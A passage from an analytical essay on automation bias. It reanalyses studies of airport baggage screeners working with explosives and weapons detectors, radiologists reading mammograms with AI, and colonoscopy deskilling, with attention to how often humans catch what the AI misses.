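Doctorow also understates how often screeners see weapons. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports worldwide insert stored images of threats into the X-rays of real bags, partly because real threats are too rare to keep screeners in practice.

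### Why the number of guns found doesn't help

TSA officers stopped 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, or around 18 a day, and about 94 percent of them were loaded, according to TSA (2025). They stopped 6,737 in 2023 and about the same number in 2025. These counts, which the TSA publishes every year, seem to contradict Doctorow because they show that officers do find guns.

But the number of guns found depends on how many passengers bring, which nobody knows, as well as on the share that officers catch. The table shows how many guns passengers would have brought to checkpoints in 2024 if officers had caught different shares of them.

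| Share of guns found | Guns carried | Guns missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,000 | 350 |
| 50% | 13,400 | 6,700 |
| 20% | 33,400 | 26,700 |
| 4% (3 in 70, as in the 2015 tests) | 155,800 | 149,100 |

All four rows are consistent with the TSA's count, but the last is probably much too pessimistic because the guns in the count differ from the items in the tests. TSA spokesperson Dan Velez told NewsNation that passengers' most common excuse is that they forgot the gun was in their bag (*TSA says US on track to break records with firearms seized*). This is likely true of most of them, although anyone caught with a loaded gun has a reason to say it. Testers are trying to get their items past officers, while passengers who forgot a gun are not, so officers could find most forgotten guns and still miss most of the items in covert tests.

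Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. Officers found 7.8 guns per million passengers in 2023 and 7.4 in 2024. Travellers may have become more careful, which is the aim of the TSA's public campaign on packing firearms. But the rate would also have fallen if passengers had brought as many guns per million as before and officers had missed a few more of them.

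## What happens when baggage screeners work with automated detection?

Unlike the covert tests, experiments can compare screeners working with and without detection software. The researchers also know which X-ray images contain a weapon and which of those the software marked.

Most of this research comes from Switzerland. At least two of the main experiments tested screeners certified under European rules, and none reports testing TSA officers. The TSA has been installing computed tomography (CT) scanners with explosives-detection software at its checkpoints, so its officers also work with automated alarms. Their training and rules for handling alarms may differ from those in the experiments.

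### How a detector marks a bag

Explosives detectors identify threats by material, while newer AI systems identify guns and knives by shape, according to CASRA, a research centre in Zurich whose staff worked on most of these experiments. An X-ray machine can measure how strongly each part of a bag absorbs X-rays at a high and a low energy, and software uses the difference to estimate what an object is made of. If the material resembles an explosive, the explosives detector puts a red frame around the object on the screener's display, but it does not check for knives.

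Developers train the newer systems on labelled X-ray images to recognise the shapes of banned items. These automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) are only now reaching checkpoints. In January 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of them named only one developer, SeeTrue (ECAC, 2026). Smiths Detection (2026) announced that its own system had won certification in April, which it said cleared the way for alarm-only screening. Canada's screening agency, CATSA, has been collecting data on one at Toronto Pearson airport, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint*.

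In most countries, a bag that triggers an explosives alarm goes automatically to a second screener for a hand search, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). In others, the first screener looks at the framed object and decides whether the alarm is right. The experiments tested this second arrangement, which lets a person overrule the machine.

### When screeners ignore correct alarms

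Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin bags that held guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a battery, a trigger, a detonator and wires, which screeners learn to recognise. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, so it is much harder to spot.

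Each screener worked with one of three simulated detectors. David Hügli (also spelled Huegli) gives the details in CASRA's newsletter. The last column shows how often screeners agreed with an alarm.

| Detector | Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Positive predictive value | Alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
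| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

With the typical detector, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. They therefore found between 43 and 57 percent of these explosives, depending on how many they spotted that the detector had missed. Searching every bag the detector marked would have caught 86 percent.

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. People who have seen many false alarms start to dismiss the true ones. This is the opposite of the error Doctorow worries about. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means reporting a threat when the detector raises an alarm, from reliance, which means clearing the bag when it doesn't. The same screener can comply too little, by dismissing correct alarms, and rely too much, by clearing bags when the detector has missed a threat.

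Hügli and his co-authors conclude that compliance depends on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Screeners accepted about 30 percent of alarms when 30 percent were correct and about 50 percent when half were. The way acceptance was counted may explain part of this match. The rates appear to combine true and false alarms, so a screener who ignored the detector's frames and judged every bag independently would still agree with more alarms from a detector that was right more often. Screeners also accepted more of the correct alarms on complete bombs, which were easier to recognize because the wires were visible, than on bare explosives.

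The screeners' scepticism also had a benefit, because they dismissed most of the typical detector's false alarms. They accepted true alarms more readily than false ones, so they were not ignoring frames at random. They sent about the same share of harmless bags for a search whichever detector they had. Searching a fifth of all bags by hand would be impractical at an airport.

The cry-wolf effect could be worse at a real checkpoint, because explosives are much rarer there. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2 percent of the images a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all of them test items or images inserted by threat image projection. At that prevalence, only 4 to 8 percent of the typical detector's alarms would be correct. For a CT-based detector that marked 80 percent of explosives and 5 percent of harmless bags, the figure would be 14 to 25 percent. Hügli recommends telling screeners to send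 every marked bag for a search when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct.

### Frames in the wrong place

An explosives detector can also make a screener miss something that isn't an explosive. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied miscues, which are alarms that mark the wrong place in an image when the target is elsewhere in it. They tested 112 screeners from one airport and analysed results from 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not finished.

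Each screener had up to 15 seconds for each of 534 images. Sixty-four contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector correctly marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, which the researchers placed differently for three groups. One group saw all the wrong alarms on harmless bags. A second saw them all on bags that contained a gun or knife, with the detector's frame around something else. The third saw half on each kind of bag.

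The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups that saw miscues than in the group that saw none. Guns are easier to see, and the group that saw only miscues found about as many guns as the group that saw none.

That figure probably understates how much a miscue reduces detection on the image it appears in. In the second group, only 16 of the 32 knives shared an image with a miscue. If the miscues did no harm elsewhere, they cut detection by about 16 points on those images. The third group's result is harder to explain, because it did just as badly on knives with only eight of them miscued. It also found fewer guns than the group without miscues, so its screeners may have been slightly weaker. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to. When every wrong frame comes with a weapon, screeners can learn to keep looking after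 they see one.

The screeners rejected most of the miscues, so they weren't mistaking the framed object for a bomb. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may have checked the framed object and then stopped searching too soon, but response times were about the same in all three groups, so they don't support this explanation.

Students did much worse in an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), which Huegli and colleagues summarise. The students looked for knives in greyscale X-rays of luggage, with an automated aid that framed suspicious areas. Correct frames helped, especially when the aid was reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the frame was in the wrong place. They lacked a screener's training and worked without the colour that makes banned items easier to find on real X-ray displays. Their aid was also meant to find knives, so a student who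 saw nothing suspicious in the frame had some reason to think there was no knife, whereas a professional knows that an explosives detector wouldn't have marked one.

### Bombs without a frame

The 2025 experiment offers some evidence on whether screeners catch what the detector misses, which ignored alarms and miscues don't show. The detector left 16 of the 64 bombs unmarked. The three groups found between 90 and 93 percent of the bombs, or about 58 to 60. Even if they found all 48 marked bombs, they must also have found at least 10 of the 16 unmarked ones. This is consistent with Huegli and colleagues' report that screeners detected most of the unmarked bombs.

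The true figure for the airport may be a bit lower, since the analysis left out the seven weakest screeners. The experiment also can't show whether the detector made anyone worse, because every group had one, so we don't know how many of those 16 bombs screeners would have found alone.

Screeners could have grown complacent about images the detector left unmarked. Only 16 of the 454 images without a frame contained a bomb, so a screener who took the missing frame to mean "no bomb" would have been right 96 percent of the time. Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners could not have grown complacent because only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, but that is a reason to distrust the alarms, and a screener who misses an unmarked bomb has trusted the absence of an alarm.

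In the 2020 experiment, screeners found between 79 and 88 percent of the complete bombs with each detector. One detector marked only 21 percent, so its users must have found at least 73 percent of the bombs it missed. This is encouraging, but screeners have little reason to relax when a detector is switched off for three bags in four.

Results were much worse when the researchers hid the bombs in electronic devices. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners and analysed data from 98. To find out whether passengers could leave electronics in their bags, they built bombs, guns and knives into laptops and other objects such as kettles and speakerphones. One group saw the devices in separate trays and had no detector. A second saw them in trays with a detector, and a third saw them inside packed bags with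 a detector. Each screener looked at 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. For the two groups with a detector, it marked 12 of the 16.

With the devices in trays, screeners missed 60 percent of the unmarked bombs. With the devices in bags, they missed 82 percent.

| Experiment | Where the bomb was | Bombs the detector marked | Unmarked bombs that screeners found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hügli and colleagues, 2020 | In a bag | 21% | At least 73% |
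| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | In a bag | 75% | At least 60% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | In a device, in a tray | 75% | 40% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | In a device, in a bag | 75% | 18% |

Whether a screener catches a bomb that the detector missed seems to depend mostly on whether the screener can recognise the bomb at all. A bomb in a laptop is hard to recognise because the laptop's own battery, wires and circuit board hide the parts screeners are trained to look for.

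Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses in the 2022 experiment to over-reliance on the detector, which is possible, but their published results don't establish it. The group without a detector searched the same trays, so its hit rate on the same four unmarked bombs would largely settle the matter, but they don't report it. They do report that this group found fewer bombs overall than the group that searched trays with a detector, which found roughly half, so unaided screeners missed about half or more. A 60 percent miss rate on the unmarked bombs might therefore be no worse than the same screeners would have had without a detector. For devices inside bags, there was no unaided group to compare with.

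The same screeners also ignored many correct alarms, 42 percent of them with trays and 54 percent with bags. Someone who can't see a bomb in a laptop, and goes by what they see, will dismiss a correct alarm because the laptop looks normal, and will clear a laptop the detector missed for the same reason. So the screeners may not have trusted the detector too little when it raised an alarm and too much when it didn't, although it seems that way.

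The detector did influence screeners somewhat. In trays, they found 58 percent of the marked bombs and 40 percent of the unmarked ones, and in bags the figures were 46 and 18 percent. If the marked and unmarked bombs were equally hard to see, the frames explain those gaps, whether by helping screeners find the marked bombs, by making them careless about the unmarked ones, or both.

On unmarked images with no target, screeners raised false alarms about 9 percent of the time in the tray group and 3 percent in the bag group. Combined with the hit rates on unmarked bombs, this gives a signal detection sensitivity (d') of about 1.1 for trays and 1.0 for bags, and a criterion of 0.8 for trays and 1.4 for bags. Screeners in the bag group were only slightly worse at telling bombs from harmless devices. The main difference was that they wanted more evidence before reporting a bomb. These figures are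 rough because they come from group averages and some of the harmless images contained no electronics.

Screeners missed 83 percent of the unmarked bombs in laptops and 60 percent of those in other devices. Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, so a different selection could have changed the averages substantially.

Both experiments also made unmarked bombs far more common than they are at checkpoints. About one unmarked image in 28 contained a bomb in the 2025 experiment, and one in 85 did in the 2022 experiment. If 1 to 2 percent of images at a checkpoint contain explosives, and a detector marks 75 percent of those and 7 percent of the rest, between one in 370 and one in 180 unmarked images would contain an explosive. Nearly all of these would be tests. The prevalence effect gives some reason to expect screeners to miss a larger share of unmarked bombs at an airport than they did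 in the experiments.

### AI that looks for guns and other banned items

Professional screeners may gain less than beginners from a system that marks guns and knives. In Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, 30 certified screeners and 31 students searched greyscale X-rays for these weapons. Half of the participants had an automated aid, which they could switch off. The aid raised the students' average detection sensitivity (d') from 1.15 to 1.49, but the screeners' average only from 2.29 to 2.33. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid mostly worked with it off.

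The screeners did report threats more readily with the aid. Their average criterion for reporting a threat fell from 0.43 to 0.17, which corresponds to a rise in hits from about 76 to 84 percent and in false alarms from about 6 to 9 percent. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, which doesn't fit its figures.) The screeners also followed the aid more than the students did, both when it raised an alarm and when it reported no target.

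None of this tests how well people catch an AI's misses, because the aid never missed a target. Screeners who cleared a bag because the aid found nothing were always right. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest next testing an aid that misses some targets.

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison that used real bags. The Chinese researchers collected 33,819 X-ray images from checkpoints at a hub airport, along with the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made about them. They then ran their own detection model on the same images, and an expert reviewed both sets of decisions. The inspectors had caught 90.3 percent of the bags with banned items, and the model caught 96.1 percent.

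| | Inspectors rejected the bag | Inspectors cleared the bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Model rejected the bag** | 7,448 | 840 |
| **Model cleared the bag** | 339 | No figure |

Huang and colleagues propose letting the model reject bags by itself and having inspectors check the ones it clears. They calculate that this would catch 100 percent of the banned items. But their total includes only items that the inspectors or the model found, so the result could hardly have been different. The paper's list of outcomes has no category for an item that both missed. Perhaps the expert checked all 19,495 bags that both had cleared and found nothing, but Huang and colleagues don't say so.

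It would be surprising if no banned items got past both the inspectors and the model. If their misses were unrelated, about 38 items would have got past both (339 × 840 ÷ 7,448), and more if the same items were hard for both. Unrelated misses would also mean that inspectors caught about 90 percent of what the model missed, but whether the misses were unrelated can't be determined from the data.

The inspectors also made their decisions without the model. About a quarter of the bags they saw contained something banned, and about 82 percent of their rejections were for power banks, a common item. Under the proposed arrangement, they would see only bags the model had cleared, and about one in 60 of those contained an item the model had missed. The calculation assumes they would search those bags as well as they searched the others.

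Huang and colleagues also consider the reverse, in which inspectors see only the bags that the model rejects, and report that this would catch 96.1 percent of banned items. That assumes inspectors would confirm every correct alarm, but they had cleared 840 of those bags at the airport. If they cleared them again, the pair would catch only 86.3 percent, which is worse than the inspectors did alone. An alarm would presumably change some of those decisions, but the cry-wolf experiments suggest not all. The model's alarms were also all for five common categories of item, including power banks, cosmetics and lighters. None were for the rare items that inspectors had found, which included knives and tools.

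A screener who knew what the AI tends to miss could look harder for those items, but explaining the system may not be enough to teach screeners this. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about an AI that marks banned items. Those who got the details knew more facts about the system but were no better at explaining why it had been right or wrong about particular X-ray images. With so few screeners, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Staufer and colleagues think practice with the system, or discussing examples of its decisions, might work better.

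Eye tracking could show whether a screener who missed an unmarked weapon never looked at it, or looked straight at it and cleared the bag. CASRA has run an experiment that measures how long screeners look at threats with and without AI that marks guns and knives. Its data could separate these two cases if the experiment included weapons that the AI had failed to mark. CASRA announced the work in June 2025 and promised to share the findings after analysing the data, but more than a year later, its *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) reported on other research.

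## Do clinicians miss more of what the AI misses?

None of the baggage experiments reports how many of the detector's misses screeners find without it, but radiology researchers have made that comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers looked at 60 mammograms without AI, then looked at the same mammograms six weeks later with Lunit's AI software. Forty of the mammograms showed a cancer, and the software had missed the cancer in 14 of those.

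The readers found a median of 71 percent of those 14 cancers without AI and 39 percent with it, so a typical reader went from finding ten to finding five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002, which is about the lowest this kind of test can produce with ten readers, so probably all ten did worse. They found most of these cancers without AI, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the fall.

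### Eye movements and false alarms

Cameras tracked where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes paused on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib, who attributes the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the change is small, about 11 pauses instead of 12 over 25 seconds. The rate of pauses also doesn't show whether a reader never looked at the tumour or looked straight at it and decided it was nothing.

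According to Hall, the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence that they weren't just tired or bored the second time, since tiredness or boredom should have affected how they searched every mammogram. The result is also slightly odd, because a reader who opens an unmarked mammogram doesn't yet know whether the AI is right. If the lack of a mark makes people search less, they should search less on healthy unmarked mammograms too. The set had only six healthy unmarked mammograms, probably too few to show a difference.

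The AI had also raised false alarms on 14 healthy women. The readers called fewer of these women back for tests with AI than without it, though they would have called back more if they had followed its marks. Their median specificity on these mammograms rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie describes one mammogram on which the AI had put three marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to call the woman back without AI, and two did with it.

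The AI's scores may explain this. The software scores each mark from 0 to 100, and Taib and colleagues displayed every mark that scored at least 10. The three marks on that woman's mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also used Lunit's software in their Swedish experiment, but counted a mammogram as positive only if it scored about 40 or more. If Taib's readers could see the scores, they may still have been deferring to the AI, by taking a score of 35 as a sign that the woman probably didn't have cancer despite the marks.

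Another possibility is that the readers became stricter about what they called suspicious. Without AI, a typical reader reported ten of the 14 missed cancers and called back 11 of the 14 healthy women with false alarms. With AI, a typical reader reported five or six of these cancers and called back eight or nine of these healthy women. In signal detection terms, the criterion rose by about 0.7 and discriminability (d') fell by about 0.3. These estimates are rough because they come from medians on two small groups of unusually deceptive mammograms, but a stricter criterion would account for much of the drop in both counts.

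### How much would readers miss in a clinic?

Everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed over the six weeks. Remembering some of the cancers would have helped the readers in the second round, so memory can't explain why they found fewer. But they may have put in less effort, or decided after the first round that they were calling back too many women. A second group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the drop in cancers found was due to the order.

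Fourteen cancers is also a small number. The agreement between the readers suggests that the result isn't due to one or two careless people, but all ten looked at the same 14 tumours. Another 14 might have been easier to notice without a mark.

The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set, so the AI missed 35 percent of the cancers. If an AI in a clinic missed 15 percent, and readers' detection rate on those cancers fell by the same 32 percentage points, readers would miss about five more cancers in every 100. The AI's correct marks could make up for that if they led readers to at least five cancers they would otherwise have missed.

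It's harder to say how the unusual set affected the readers' behaviour. A reader who kept finding cancers that the AI had missed would have had good reason to stop trusting it. Readers in a clinic would see such misses far less often, so deference could be worse in practice. But two-thirds of the mammograms in the set showed cancer, and readers tend to call more images suspicious when cancer is common. In a clinic they would probably find fewer than 71 percent of these cancers without AI, so the AI would have less room to lower that rate.

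Hall reports that the readers were very experienced with mammograms but had limited experience with AI. With more use, they might learn to distrust the AI where it is weak, or come to trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, thinks even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when a software update changes its performance.

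### When the AI suggests the wrong category

The best-known earlier experiment used a simulated AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that includes categories for normal, harmless and suspicious findings. The AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on all the first ten, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

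| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI misled them.

These figures measure whether radiologists chose the right category, not how often they missed cancer. For example, a radiologist who rates a normal breast as having a harmless finding has chosen the wrong category, but the patient may need no further tests either way. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which would lead to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers. All the radiologists saw the AI's suggestions throughout, so the experiment can't show how well they would have rated those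 12 mammograms without them.

Counting only wrong categories can also understate the harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong estimates affected the trainees' recommendations for the patient more than their choice of category. Even when they had chosen the right category, they changed their recommendation to fit the wrong estimate 19 percent of the time.

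AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that also tested whether it helps to read the image before seeing the AI's advice. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers raised or lowered 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendations 36 percent of the time. When they read the mammogram first, they switched from a correct judgment to the AI's wrong one 34 percent of the time. The 36 percent may even include errors they would have made without AI, whereas the 34 percent counts only changes of mind. Independent first reading is supposed to protect the reviewer's judgment. It does protect the initial search, but in this experiment it didn't stop the radiologists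 from abandoning correct judgments.

Both rates fell to about 17 or 18 percent when a heatmap showed the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps seem to have made people less deferential, although Doctorow, citing Green's review, says that explanations make people more so. But the session with heatmaps came last, so practice may have helped. The researchers had also altered the recommendations but presumably not the heatmaps, so a mismatch between the two may have revealed the error. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, its heatmap may be consistent with the mistake.

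The AI's error rate in Milan was far higher than a clinic would accept, and according to the article, these figures should not be used to predict how often radiologists would make mistakes in ordinary screening.

### Why other experiments seem to disagree

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a much smaller fall in sensitivity than Taib and colleagues did, but they measured it across all cancers. Their radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with AI, six weeks after reading them without it. The table shows the radiologists' results after they had discussed any mammogram that either of two readers had flagged, a step that the AI's results did not include.

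| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With AI, sensitivity fell 7 percent in relative terms and specificity rose 28 percent. The time two radiologists needed to read a mammogram fell 38 percent, from 21 to 13 seconds, though some of the drop may be because they had seen the images before.

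The radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's on both measures. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, because the woman was healthy, and 57 were wrong. The radiologists were more likely to dismiss subtle signs, such as distorted breast tissue, than tiny specks of calcium, which are more distinctive. With AI, they also found 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres, but only six fewer larger ones.

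This experiment may agree with Taib and colleagues' more closely than it seems to. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed. The AI alone had missed 118. If those 118 included all 39 of the newly missed cancers and none of the 16 newly found, the share of the AI's misses that the radiologists caught fell by 33 percentage points, almost the same as in Taib's experiment. That is the largest fall consistent with these figures. Some of the 39 misses probably have nothing to do with the AI, because radiologists don't always give the same answer when they read an image twice.

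The table also suggests that the same AI could push radiologists in the other direction. It was stricter than the study's radiologists, who had adopted a loose standard on a set full of cancers, but it caught a larger share of the cancers than the original screening radiologists did. If using the AI had brought those radiologists' performance closer to its own, they would have found more cancers overall, even if they found fewer of the ones it missed. Only results from screening programmes can show whether that happens.

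In a 2025 Dutch study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that AI helped 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity was 87 percent rather than 82, and their specificity was 91 percent rather than 89, though either difference could be due to chance. A combined measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), rose more clearly, from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC can be read as the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it.

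Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked directly at 9.5 percent of the breast with AI, compared with 11.1 percent without it, and spent 5.4 seconds on the area containing the tumour instead of 4.4. This is efficient when the AI is right, but looking at less of the breast could make it easier to miss an unmarked tumour. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move more quickly through normal cases. A low score on a mammogram with cancer would presumably reassure them too.

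The Dutch study offered much less opportunity to see this problem, because its AI was so accurate that following it would usually have been the right choice. Jeremy Wolfe, who led the 2005 experiment on rare targets, notes in an editorial that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes him as saying that the AI could have caught every cancer in the set at a setting that also flagged half the healthy women.

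AI marks don't always narrow a radiologist's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers with boxes on the image took longer and looked at more of the lungs than readers without them. They also found the marked abnormality sooner and spent longer on it. They may have used the extra time to check the rest of the image, but a pilot study can't show that radiologists in general would.

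In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 88 to 97 percent, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The experiment didn't test how well radiologists find aneurysms that an AI misses, because every scan had either a false AI alarm or an aneurysm that the AI had correctly marked.

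Kim and colleagues did test how these radiologists handle false alarms. Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63 percent of the places the AI falsely marked. With AI, the figure was only 23 percent. For the three most experienced, it was 63 percent either way. The inexperienced radiologists reacted to false alarms in the opposite way to Taib's readers. Experience is one likely reason, but the instructions also differed. Kim and colleagues told their radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, and had shown them five examples in which the AI was right.

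Afterwards, many of the radiologists said they worried little about aneurysms the software might miss, because they assumed its makers had set it to catch nearly everything. That assumption did no harm in this experiment, but it could lead them to search less carefully with an AI that did miss aneurysms.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that radiologists defer to AI. Four radiologists checked mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them. They were better at overturning a wrong opinion from the AI than one from a person. After allowing for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI.

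The extra corrections were mainly of false alarms, though. Across all the readings, the first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader caught only 20 of those misses (38 percent). The published count combines misses by the AI with misses by people, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists were better at catching one kind than the other. But it gives little reason to think that being good at rejecting an AI's false alarms makes someone good at finding what it missed.

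The radiologists' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct AI marks, so they missed cancers that the AI had found. The AI and the human first readers had been about equally sensitive, but final sensitivity was 85 percent when the AI read first and 91 percent when a person did. As with the baggage screeners who ignored explosives alarms, a reviewer can trust an AI too little when it marks something and still fail to find what it misses.

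The briefing participants received may explain some of the difference from the other experiments. Sossavi's radiologists had read a summary of the AI's performance and its common mistakes, whereas Kim's and Dratsch's had seen only correct examples before the AI began to make errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites several experiments in which people's reliance on computer marks depended on what they had heard about them. Identifying the first reader also seems to help. Sossavi's radiologists corrected 19 percent of the first reader's errors when they knew whether it was an AI or a person, and 14 percent when they didn't.

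The most important difference between the experiments is probably how often the AI missed something. The AI in Kim's study missed no aneurysms, and the AI in the Dutch study rated most cancers as highly suspicious. In the UK and Swedish experiments, the AI missed about a third of the cancers, and readers using it missed cancers they had found without it. The reading with AI always came second in both experiments, which may have exaggerated this loss.

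### Does working with AI wear away skill?

Reviewers also need to be good at finding cancers without help, because the AI doesn't flag the ones it misses. If working with AI weakens that ability, telling reviewers to ignore its output won't be enough. None of the experiments above tested what happens to radiologists after months or years of working with AI. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video.

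In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced this software in late 2021. After that, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor used the software (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The study examined only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

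The fall of six percentage points is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, and that it's unclear whether every patient in the later group had been randomly assigned to a colonoscopy without AI. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which makes the fall more surprising because men have more adenomas. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for differences like this, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

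The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, even if they are as good as ever at recognising them.

The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. But chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

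Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, so a change of habit seems more likely. Zhou mentions an earlier eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when detection software was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to mark something might keep searching less widely without it. They could probably correct this habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

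van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable explanation, which they call "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds growths, doctors may practise that less and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This only becomes unsafe, they argue, if hospitals let the skills wither that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors improved at anything else.

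In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They added that many trials compare colonoscopy with AI to colonoscopy without it, and that the same doctors may do both. If using AI makes these doctors worse without it, the trials will exaggerate how much AI helps.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

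| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate also looks higher afterwards than before, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did very few of the later colonoscopies. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Three of the six got worse after using AI and three got better, which is about what chance would produce.

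Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the colonoscopies without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, but that would be little help to a hospital that uses AI every day and depends on its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

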